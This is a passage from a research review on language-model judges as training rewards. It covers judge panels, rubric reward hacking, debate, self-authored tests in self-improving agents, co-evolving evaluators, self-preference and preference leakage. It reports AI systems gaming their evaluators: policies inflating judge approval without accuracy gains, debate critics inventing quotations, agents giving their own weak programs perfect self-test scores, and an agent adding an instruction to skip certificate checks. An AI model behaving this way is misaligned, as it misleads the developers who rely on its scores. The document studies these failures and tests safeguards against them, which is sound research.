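In the run shown in the table, the panel accepted 581 wrong answers. Independent judges with the same three false-positive rates would have accepted about 497, or 47% of all the wrong answers. This suggests that most of the panel's failure came from its members' high error rates rather than from errors they shared.

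Training against the panel didn't help, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

### Selection without training, and a second model

Zhou found a similar effect when a judge only selected among finished programs. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 recent programming problems, this time with no limit on its reasoning, and then judged them itself. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the pass rate on hidden tests was 20 points with one solution per problem and 59 points with the judge's pick from 16.

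The acceptance rate was bound to rise, because a lenient judge will nearly always accept at least one of 16 attempts. The pass rate on the hidden tests is more informative, and it rose only from 27% to 29%, so the judge's choice was barely better than a random one.

Using Qwen3-8B as the judge reduced the gap to 38 points. When Zhou changed a Llama judge's instructions from strict to lenient, the judge went from 11 points too strict to 72 points too lenient on the same programs.

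In a second full training experiment, Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both system and judge, with five random seeds. In three runs, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points without a significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no inflation, so a single run could have missed the problem.

The inflated Gemma runs also produced much longer outputs, and 40% to 44% of them hit the length limit. With Qwen, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average. The two models may have learned different ways to get favorable verdicts from their judges.

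### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be more careful achieved little. In an audit of 128 questions, Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to solve each problem before grading and to reject answers when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. This false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, and could accept only if the two matched. On the full test set, hiding the system's answer until the judge had solved the problem gave a false-positive rate of about 1%, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

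A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so the limit was about 7%. Its false-positive rate was 71.9%, which means the "independent" solution it wrote under the first instruction was following the answer it had been shown.

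Zhou attributes the improvement to the commitment, but the stricter procedure also prevented the judge from accepting an answer that differed from its own. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge also had only 256 tokens for its reply, while the model that solved the problems could use up to 2,048 for reasoning. Some of the improvement there may have come from having more tokens for calculation.

The procedure also worked as a training reward. Over three runs with Qwen3-4B, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But accuracy stayed flat, so the reward prevented score inflation without improving the system.

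The remedy has two conditions:

- **The judge must be able to solve the task.** On the programming problems, writing its own solution first cut the gap for the Qwen3-8B judge from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64.
- **The answer must be easy to match.** Two numbers either agree or they don't. Two good summaries of a contract may share hardly a sentence.

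The first condition limits how useful the remedy is. A judge that solves 93% of the problems could supply the answers itself, and developers need help most when the system is better than any judge they have.

The main experiment is also somewhat artificial. The model scored about 20% with its reasoning suppressed but could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to think, and a developer would rarely train a system under that restriction. The programming test shows that a large gap can arise without the restriction, but it involved no training. Almost all the training runs used school mathematics, and a single author carried out both the original experiments and the replications.

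### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions without a single correct answer. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was a judge's score for the answer on that rubric. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on about 80% of criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and was not used in training.

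Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, agreed with the panel. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

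The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. Sometimes they accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion, such as one that named a drug but left out the dose. Sometimes they read something into the answer that wasn't there, and sometimes they accepted a statement that was on the right topic but made the wrong claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

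This seems to contradict Zhou, who found that stronger judges helped little. But Zhou's strongest judge had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-OSS-120B, and still ended with a gap of 53 points when it trained against its own verdicts. Zhou's judges also had to decide whether a whole answer was correct, while the rubric judges checked specific points.

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly still can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained against the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness,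 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. A model can earn most of the points by writing more, and the trained models' answers became longer and contained more false claims. The evidence linking these changes to the rubrics' weighting is correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics.

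Zhou's experiment has no equivalent of this failure, because an exact match with the right number leaves nothing out. For open-ended answers, a developer could have an excellent judge and still train a worse system. Later work has tried to address this. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so that researchers can see when a system starts to exploit them.

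Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise while training is working, because the model is learning to do what the rubric requires without being shown it. In all four main runs, the measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, it stopped rising in mid-training while the training reward kept going up.

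These results depend on a panel of language models, and Zhou's experiments give reason to be wary of such panels. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and scientific experts, and it agreed with them about as well as experts agree with one another. The model never trained against the panel, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel could share errors with the training judges. They also ran each configuration only once.

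*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a reference model can fail. The researchers trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used those judges to train other models. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the reference model's scores eventually fell, and using larger judges only delayed the fall. With judges that did reason, the scores kept rising, but the researchers read the answers and found text that misled the judge instead of doing the task. From the scores alone, they would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a reasoning judge also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

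### Debate with a weaker judge

Debate is meant to help a judge that is weaker than the system it grades. One model, the solver, gives an answer, another, the critic, argues that it is wrong, and the judge decides after reading both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play both roles, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

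Without a critic, the judge's scores for the solver rose throughout training, but the solver's accuracy on new problems rose and then fell. Soon nearly all of the solver's answers contained text that imitated the judge or a critic, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak.

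| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. The 2-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

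Their run without a critic is consistent with Zhou's main finding that a fixed judge's approval can keep rising when accuracy doesn't. But Zhou's model never became more accurate, whereas this run shows that training on a judge's verdicts can help for a while, as in the 2022 experiment. The Google runs used far more powerful models and a different training algorithm, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

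A critic can point to the line that contains a mistake, whereas three judges on a panel like Zhou's may all miss it when they read the same convincing solution. The critic also means that the judge doesn't need to solve the problem alone. Flash Lite solved only about 67% of these problems, so even if it had committed to its own answers first, Zhou's limit would have allowed it to accept a third of the solver's wrong answers, and possibly more if the solver's hardest problems were also hard for the judge.

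The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Instructing the critic to be honest made no difference, since the reward for winning soon overrode the instruction. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and restricting its replies to 50 words, the critic began to bluff and invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a chance to reply undid much of the damage.

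Other evidence on debate is less encouraging. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of its problems at the start, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning.

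Debate doesn't require an answer that a program can match, so developers could also use it for medical advice or contract summaries, where Zhou's remedy doesn't work. Nobody knows yet whether it would help there. Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, and they expect judges to find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when there is no objective answer.

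## Experiments in which the evaluator evolves too

Once a system has learned its evaluator's weaknesses, an obvious response is to get a better evaluator. Several research groups have built this step into the loop, so that the evaluator changes along with the system it grades, but these changes may also make the evaluator worse.

### Arguments for and against a changing evaluator

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, studied four sources of reward for coding agents: test suites, rubrics for front-end work, users, and an automated agent that checks long tasks. Careful design suppressed reward hacking, but the team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a system becomes more capable, so the evaluator has to develop with it.

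Besides exploitation, another reason for this is that a fixed evaluator eventually stops providing a useful training signal. Suppose a chatbot's answers have come to meet all five criteria in a rubric. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* explains that training then stalls because shifting a little probability from one answer to another changes the expected score in proportion to the difference between their scores, which is now zero. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), an article about the work of Iacob and colleagues, likewise describes a fixed test as a ceiling on an agent's progress.

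The main argument for freezing the evaluator is that it prevents criterion drift. Pu, Gao and colleagues warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that higher scores may reflect only a change in what the evaluator measures. A system that controls its evaluator can also take a shortcut. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running self-improving agents, gives the example of an agent that has to prove a theorem but can weaken it or add a convenient assumption. *L3M* therefore requires someone other than the optimiser to hold the evaluation criteria.

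These positions are compatible, because replacing a judge with one that agrees better with experts is very different from letting a system write itself an easier test. The experiments differ mainly in how much control the system has over its evaluator.

### Agents that write their own tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, gave the system the most control. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could edit both its program and its tests, and it received only the results of those tests. The researchers scored the programs on hidden games with slightly altered conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous move.

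At the end, the self-assigned scores were at least 0.70 out of 1 for all 35 combinations of model and game, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a score of 1 in every game.

| Game | Random moves | GPT-5.5's program | Human reference | GPT-5.5's own test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
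| Space Invaders | 148 | 272 | 1,669 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 0 | 42,055 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 879 | 6,952 | 1.00 |

Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and then lost it. In one Breakout run, a program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. It passed almost all of its own tests throughout.

Collusion can happen without cheating when the same model writes a program and its tests. For example, a model that wrongly assumes the ball always bounces at the same angle will build that assumption into both, so the tests won't catch the mistake.

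Guo and colleagues tried two rules to keep the self-written tests reliable. One let the model strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of six models did worse at Breakout than with no rule. A model can make its tests harder in situations that rarely occur in the game, and a program can beat a trivial one even if it is much worse than its predecessor.

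They also prove a limit on any gate that relies only on what the agent can see. Such a gate can make two errors, rejecting a harmless edit or accepting a harmful one, and the rates of these errors satisfy

false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV.

TV (total variation distance) measures how much the visible evidence differs between harmless and harmful edits. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of edit give to the same event. The left-hand side of the formula equals 1 minus the gate's discrimination, so the discrimination can't exceed TV. For example, if the agent sees only whether its tests pass, and they pass after 95% of harmless edits and 85% of harmful ones, no gate based on this evidence can have a discrimination above 0.10. The limit is much less restrictive when self-written tests do distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones.

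The researchers' remedy is an outside gate called SEAL. It runs the current program and the new one on hidden games, rejects the new one if it is clearly worse, and sends the agent only its accept-or-reject decision. After a rejection, both the program and its tests revert to their previous versions. The researchers used separate games for the final scores.

SEAL raised the average Breakout score for all six models, with Gemini-3-Flash's rising from 7.9 to 30.0. In 12 comparisons on three other games, SEAL did better in nine, tied in two and did worse in one. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without SEAL, so the gate had no good program to protect.

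The gate can also accept a worse program. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted a program that raised the score on the gate's games from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score on the final games from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates. SEAL also allows small losses relative to the current program. If the tolerance were 5%, ten successive edits could reduce the score to about 60% of the original. Also comparing every candidate with the best earlier version would prevent losses from accumulating in this way.

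### Rubrics written for each batch of answers

DynamicRubric, a method from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, gives the system no direct control over its evaluator. One model reads several of the system's current answers to a question, then writes yes-or-no criteria that are meant to distinguish between them. A second model, which stays frozen, applies the criteria. Training alternates between the criteria writer and the system.

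The criteria writer earns a reward for splitting the answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, it contributes v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when half the answers meet it and zero when all of them do. This discourages vacuous criteria, but it doesn't encourage criteria that favour good answers over bad ones. For example, "has an even number of words" could earn the full 0.25. Reversing every yes and no would also leave the reward unchanged, although the rubric would then give the worst answers the highest scores.

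Labelled examples provide the missing direction. For each question, the training data contain seven other answers in a known order of quality, which the criteria writer doesn't see. The writer gets a higher reward if the criteria it wrote for the system's answers also put these seven in the right order. The paper calls them anchors, but they are tuning examples because they are used to train the evaluator.

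The researchers used this evaluator to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 38.5% to 67.1%. Training with fixed rubrics from a model almost thirty times as large raised the win rate to 58.5%. These answers were judged by other language models, which may share some of the evaluator's preferences. Qwen3-8B also improved on mathematics, science and coding questions with checkable answers, which is stronger evidence of a real gain.

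Another experiment tested the Qwen Team's claim more directly. After one round of training, the researchers continued to train the system with either the existing criteria writer or one updated on the system's new answers. The updated writer led to larger gains on all four benchmarks of open-ended writing, but it had received an extra round of training, which could account for some of its advantage. The researchers also gave the criteria writer equal amounts of extra training on either the system's new answers or its old ones. Training on the new answers improved the writer's judgement more than training on the old ones, which sometimes made it worse.

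### A metric assembled from small detectors

Zhang and colleagues developed Double Ratchet, a method for tasks that have no reliable metric. It evolves a metric together with an agent's *skills*, the pieces of knowledge that the agent can reuse in later tasks.

The metric combines small detectors, each of which checks for one flaw. For a sales report, one detector might check for figures without a source and another for a missing conclusion. An evolutionary search tries different combinations and favours those that agree with ten labelled examples. It also uses consensus over unlabelled outputs to keep the metric from overfitting to those ten. The result is audited against a set of locked anchor examples.

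Zhang and colleagues tested the method on writing code, translating questions into database queries, and writing reports. They compared it with the same skill loop driven by correct answers or, where there were none, the best available rubric. On held-out tasks, the evolved metric produced 88–110% of that loop's gain. This percentage measures how useful the metric was for improving skills, not how often its verdicts were right. A high percentage means less for reports, because the comparison loop may have raised its scores by exploiting flaws in the rubric.

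The evolved skills began to exploit the report rubric. An independent judge caught this, which the rubric could not have done because the skills had learned to satisfy it. Adding one detector fixed the problem, and a judge that knew the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

### When the judge can't see a skill fail

Loops of this kind must also remove bad skills. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which skills written by language models were, on average, no better than having no skills. A library that keeps every skill can therefore fill up with useless or harmful instructions.

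*The Blind Curator* (2026) examines how a biased judge can silently stop a system from removing failing skills. Suppose a loop removes any skill that succeeds less than half the time. If the judge accepts every success but also 40% of the failures, a skill that succeeds only 30% of the time appears to succeed 58% of the time, so it stays. If the judge accepts at least half of the failures, even a skill that always fails appears to meet the standard. The library would look healthy in the log, with no skills that need removing.

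The same bias can have the opposite effect under another rule. *Beyond Gain* (2026) studies a rule that removes a skill when the model does well enough without it, on the grounds that a model that has learned a task no longer needs help with it. A judge that accepts failures could make the model seem ready too early, and the loop would remove a useful skill. Developers should therefore check how a judge's errors affect the decision its verdicts are used for.

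### Replacing the judge between epochs

The Red Queen Gödel Machine of Iacob and colleagues can change both the evaluator and the system, but only under fixed rules. In one experiment, it evolved an AI writer of scientific papers and an AI reviewer that graded them. The search works as follows:

1. It divides the run into periods called *epochs*. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer grades all the papers.
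2. Meanwhile, a language model edits the code of both writers and reviewers, which produces new versions of each. It sees results only from the training data.
3. At the end of the epoch, the new reviewers compete with the frozen one on papers with known accept-or-reject decisions. The highest score wins, and a tie keeps the old reviewer.
4. If a new reviewer wins, the search deletes every score that depended on the old one. It has the new reviewer grade old papers again only when it returns to the version that wrote them.
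5. Optionally, the AI papers that the old reviewer accepted form an *adversarial pool*. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them.

In step 3, reviewers compete on a cautious estimate of their accuracy, so that none can win with a few lucky verdicts. Under the method's assumptions, there is only a 5% chance that a reviewer's true accuracy is below this estimate. A reviewer that is right on 5 of 5 papers gets 0.61, while one that is right on 90 of 100 gets about 0.84.

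The gating set in step 3, the training set and the locked test set each have 100 papers. Iacob and colleagues prove that if each estimate is within η of a reviewer's true score on the gating set, the winner can be at most 2η worse than the reviewer it replaces. If estimates are off by up to 5 points, for example, a replacement could score up to 10 points lower. The guarantee covers only the gating set, so reviewers could still drift in how they judge faults that the AI writer makes but that are rare in the human-written papers.

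Deleting old scores also doesn't remove the code they favoured. Pu and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in a benchmark for a self-editing agent. The agent added an instruction to skip a security check on website certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. A better reviewer may likewise inherit writers with habits that its predecessor rewarded, and it will remove those habits only if it can detect them.

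### More accepted papers, but no human readers

Iacob and colleagues compared their writer with one from a similar search whose reviewer never changed. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers graded them.

| Reviewer | Accepted from fixed-reviewer search | Accepted from co-evolved search |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompt from Sakana | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from earlier research | 12% | 40% |
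| Reviewer from the fixed-reviewer search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the co-evolved search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The co-evolved writer's lead didn't come from the reviewer evolved in its own search. Without that reviewer, it averages 43.7%, against 25.7% for the other writer. Extra computation wasn't the main cause either. The co-evolved writer in the table came from a search about five times as long, but a co-evolved writer found with roughly equal effort still averaged 38.8%.

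A more serious problem is that both writers and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5. If that model favors a certain kind of paper, λ could be high for every reviewer. No person graded the papers. Acceptance rates for the co-evolved writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86% across reviewers, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel.

Shared taste is less likely to distort coding results because tests check the programs. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, the co-evolved agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the fixed-evaluator agent solved 75.0%, a difference of two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the difference was three tasks out of 166. These results are weak evidence that co-evolution helps.

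For mathematical proofs, whether the best co-evolved system beat a hand-designed one depended on which graders were included. The co-evolved system averaged 4.33 out of 7 points, compared with 4.07 for the hand-designed system. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader from the co-evolved search, the co-evolved system scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08. The co-evolved system still beat the system from the fixed-evaluator search, which averaged 3.60.

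The adversarial pool was meant to correct *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour AI-written work like its own. The reviewer from the fixed-reviewer search accepted 45% of human papers but 64–86% of AI papers. A reviewer selected with the pool accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of papers by the co-evolved writers. However, it was less accurate on human papers, at 80% compared with 84% for the best reviewer from the same run.

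Similar acceptance rates don't prove that the reviewer had become fair, because fairness depends on how good the AI papers were, and nobody had established the right verdict for them. If the old reviewer accepted an AI paper, the pool counts it as one to reject, even if it deserved acceptance. The new reviewer also accepted only 10% of the papers from the fixed-reviewer search. Those papers may have been worse, or the co-evolved writers may have adapted to this line of reviewers. Expert grades for a sample of AI papers could distinguish these possibilities.

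### What happened when researchers removed a safeguard

Each of these methods combines several safeguards, so a good overall result doesn't show which ones are necessary. Researchers have tested some of the safeguards by removing or replacing them and rerunning the experiment.

| Method | What they removed or replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Double Ratchet | Safeguards based on labelled anchors | The metric became vacuous |
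| Double Ratchet | Evolutionary lifecycle | The metric did not collapse |
| DynamicRubric | Ranked example answers | Evaluator's average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.9% |
| DynamicRubric | Reward for splitting answers | Evaluator's average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 52.7% |
| SEAL | Hidden games, with the agent's own tests as the gate instead | Average Breakout score fell from 15.4 to 13.9 |
| SEAL | Secrecy of the gate's scores | Average Breakout score fell for five of six models |
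| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Replacement of the reviewer | The reviewer ended up accepting all the writer's validation papers |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Adversarial pool | Agreement with human grades for proofs fell from 67.3% to 58.8% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Deletion of old scores | Reviewer replacements stopped as outdated scores piled up |

Labelled examples were vital in Double Ratchet but made little difference in DynamicRubric. Double Ratchet searches over small detectors and can find combinations that hardly ever report a drawback, and detectors that never report one agree with one another perfectly. DynamicRubric starts with a language model that already has some information about what makes a good answer, and its reward for distinguishing between answers directly penalises a vacuous rubric.

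DynamicRubric's test was also fairly easy. The researchers trained the evaluator without the ranked answers, but only on answers from one fixed system. That system could not learn to exploit the evaluator over several rounds, which is when a wrong direction would do the most damage.

The accuracy figures may also exaggerate the importance of splitting answers. The untrained evaluator got only 36.4% on one benchmark of paired answers, where random guessing would get 50%. Ties probably counted as errors, so an evaluator could improve its score just by producing fewer ties.

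It is unclear how much of SEAL's benefit came from the outside audit. In a small comparison with four models and equal numbers of proposed edits, programs averaged 7.7 points without a gate, 13.9 with a gate based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain therefore came from having a gate that could keep the old version, even without outside evidence. In the larger Breakout experiment, though, the five models with complete results averaged 9.8 without a gate, 9.6 with the agent's own tests, and 21.6 with SEAL, but the number of proposed edits wasn't equal. Guo and colleagues' claim that self-improvement needs an outside signal is plausible, but the comparison with equal numbers of edits supports it only weakly.

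The evidence for secrecy is similar. Revealing the gate's scores never raised a model's average, and for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro the average fell from 35.1 to 12.7. But each average comes from three runs, and for every model the spread of results with secrecy overlaps the spread without it.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, removing reviewer replacement had the clearest effect. By the end, the fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer provide any guidance. Only half of the human papers in the data had been accepted. The effects of removing the adversarial pool are less certain because the margins of error are wide. A search in which graders could evolve but never took over the grading reached 65.7% agreement with human grades, close to the full method's 67.3%.

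None of these tests removed the labelled papers and proofs used to decide which evaluator takes over. These labelled examples are the Red Queen Gödel Machine's main protection against drift, but nobody has measured how much they help. An experiment could measure this by letting reviewers replace one another without the labels and having people grade the resulting papers.

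## Evidence of favouritism and shared errors between judge and judged

The writers and reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine ran on the same model, so the reviewers may have accepted papers that an unrelated expert would reject. Such collusion can arise when a judge prefers its own text or text from a system that learned from the judge's writing, or when it makes the same mistakes as the system and so overlooks them. Two models could also cooperate deliberately, but the experiments described here don't test for that.

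### Judges that prefer their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked self-preference to *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own outputs from other texts. They had language models compare news summaries. Models that were better at picking out their own summaries also favoured them more, and fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text increased its preference for that text. "Self" here means only that the same model is prompted separately as writer and judge, and it can favour its own text without recognising it.

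However, the preference may be deserved. If a model writes better summaries than its competitors, any fair judge should choose them. News summaries can't show whether the preference is deserved, because people disagree about which of two summaries is better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven models solved mathematics problems, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote programs. Each then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, seeing every pair in both orders. To separate deserved from harmful self-preference, the researchers looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

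Models that were better at solving problems chose their own answers more often and were also more accurate judges. In these mathematics pairs, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 such pairs, and the judge chooses it in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Then 88 of the 96 choices in its own favour (92%) are correct, yet it chooses its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. The 80% is the relevant figure for a developer who wants the judge to catch errors made by the same model.

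### How much of it is favouritism

Even a judge that backs its own mistakes may not be favouring itself. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and it might vote for anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by adding a control group. They kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior one from another model. For each judge,

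favouritism = average probability of a vote for its own inferior answer − average probability of a vote for another model's inferior answer.

This is a version of the collusion test described at the start. The researchers applied it to four earlier experiments, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In half of the experiments, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

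| Judge and task | Probability of a vote for its own inferior answer | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65% | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the same questions | 62% | 19 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the same questions | 36% | 0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21% | −4 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

In the last row, GPT-4 was *less* likely to vote for its own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker ones. This casts doubt on the 2024 result, but GPT-5 rather than people decided which summaries were weaker. Each row is also based on only 50 to 145 weaker answers, and the judges are old models, so current ones may behave differently.

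The control would be unfair if other models' wrong answers were easier to spot than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only control answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's answer. The results were similar, though less precise.

Large models still showed clear favouritism on the knowledge questions, but most of their errors came from generally poor judgement, which the control doesn't fix. Qwen2.5-72B gave a 43% probability even to other models' wrong answers. Replacing it with an equally weak judge from another company would remove the 19 points of favouritism but leave most of the errors.

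Asking the judge to reason before voting may not help much either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to back their own mistakes. When Roytburg and colleagues ran a similar test with their control, the results were inconsistent, and favouritism seemed to increase in the Qwen models.

### Judges that prefer their own students

Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one. If they then use the larger model, or a closely related one, as the judge, it may favour habits that the small model learned from that text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this *preference leakage* in a paper of the same title.

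The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, which gave them three students that differed only in their teacher. They started from models without instruction training so that no earlier teacher could interfere. They then compared the students in pairs on two chatbot benchmarks, with the teachers as judges.

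The preference leakage score measures how much a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50%, and its win rate with its own teacher is 10 percentage points, or 20%, above that average. The final score averages this percentage over the two students.

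| Teachers, also used as judges | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% would result if each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins. The scores are high only in the pairs with Gemini, but the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that they are fair. If they had the same preferences, each would favour the other's student as much as its own, and a score based on the difference between them would not detect this. Human labels could reveal this shared bias.

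The score depended heavily on how closely the judge and teacher were related. In the comparison between GPT-4o's and Gemini's Mistral students, the average score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were sister models of the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from older series. But when the teacher was a model trained on the judge's text, the score was around 20%. A judge's preference can therefore pass through an intermediate model, and a developer who checks only who wrote the training data may miss it.

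Leakage also depended on how the students learned. Students that imitated the teacher's answers had a leakage score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for students whose teacher only chose the better of two answers. Mixing in human-written text reduced leakage roughly in proportion to the amount added, with no threshold below which it vanished.

Self-recognition doesn't seem to explain this. When asked directly, the judges identified their students' answers at about the rate expected by chance. A small trained classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time, so the students' answers did contain traces of their teachers. These traces may influence a judge's preferences even if the judge can't identify the author.

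Evidence from real leaderboards is more limited. Three Vicuna models, which Li, Sun and colleagues treat as students of GPT-4, ranked 1.33 places higher on average on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes, but such a small difference across only three models could have many causes.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge with no stylistic preference can still favour a system if both tend to get the same questions wrong. Measuring this requires care, because two accurate models will usually agree just by being right.

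Suppose a judge and a system each answer 1,000 questions with four options. The judge is right 80% of the time and the system 70%.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 650 | 50 |
| System wrong | 150 | 150 |

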